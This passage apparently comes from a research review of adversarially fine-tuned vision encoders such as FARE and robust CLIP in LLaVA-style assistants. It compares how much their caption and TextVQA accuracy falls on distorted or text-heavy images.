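Clean benchmarks mostly contain clear photographs, and fine-tuned encoders can do much worse on poor ones. *Robust-LLaVA* measured how far COCO caption scores fell between the mildest and most severe levels of common distortions. In fog, the score fell by 14% with CLIP, 84% with FARE and 57% with the robust ViT-G. In snow, it fell by 14%, 50% and 25%. FARE held up slightly better than CLIP on only a few distortions, such as JPEG compression. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that robust CLIP did worse than the original in most tests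 with natural image variations, including question answering.

Reading text is another weakness. The table gives clean accuracy on TextVQA, with FARE trained at 4/255.

| Study | Original CLIP | FARE | Robustly pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 37.1% | 27.6% | not tested |
| *Double Visual Defense* | 46.1% | 27.1% | 45.1% |
| *Robust-LLaVA* (ViT-G) | 44.1% | 33.4% | 24.3% |
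| Malik and colleagues, 2026 (ViT-L) | 42.9% | 31.0% | 39.0% |

Part of the gap in *Double Visual Defense* comes from resolution. Its 46.1% is for CLIP at 336 × 336 pixels, and the 224-pixel version scored 37.0% in another test. But FARE's accuracy was still more than a quarter lower than CLIP's when Malik and colleagues used 336 pixels for both. ΔLLaVA's near-normal score suggests that a robust encoder can still read text, at least on clean images. ImageNet labels rarely depend on reading, so fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs may do little to preserve that ability.

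### Newer assistants

Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that uses a frozen encoder. Many newer assistants train the encoder together with the language model, so their encoders no longer match the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after such an assistant has been trained, using its own encoder as the target, but they did not test this. The order of training may matter. When Malik and colleagues also updated their robust encoder while training LLaVA on attacks, the average caption score under the strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

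Newer designs are still vulnerable. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that attacks reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, whose encoder differs substantially from CLIP's, to 28.7% on captioning and 37.9% on question answering. The paper's defence leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the result does not show how well adversarial fine-tuning would work.

The LLaVA experiments also stop at 336 × 336 pixels. Assistants that accept larger images give an attacker more pixels to change. People also use them to read scanned documents and screenshots, where small print matters more than in TextVQA's photographs. It is unknown how much of their ability to read small print would survive adversarial fine-tuning.
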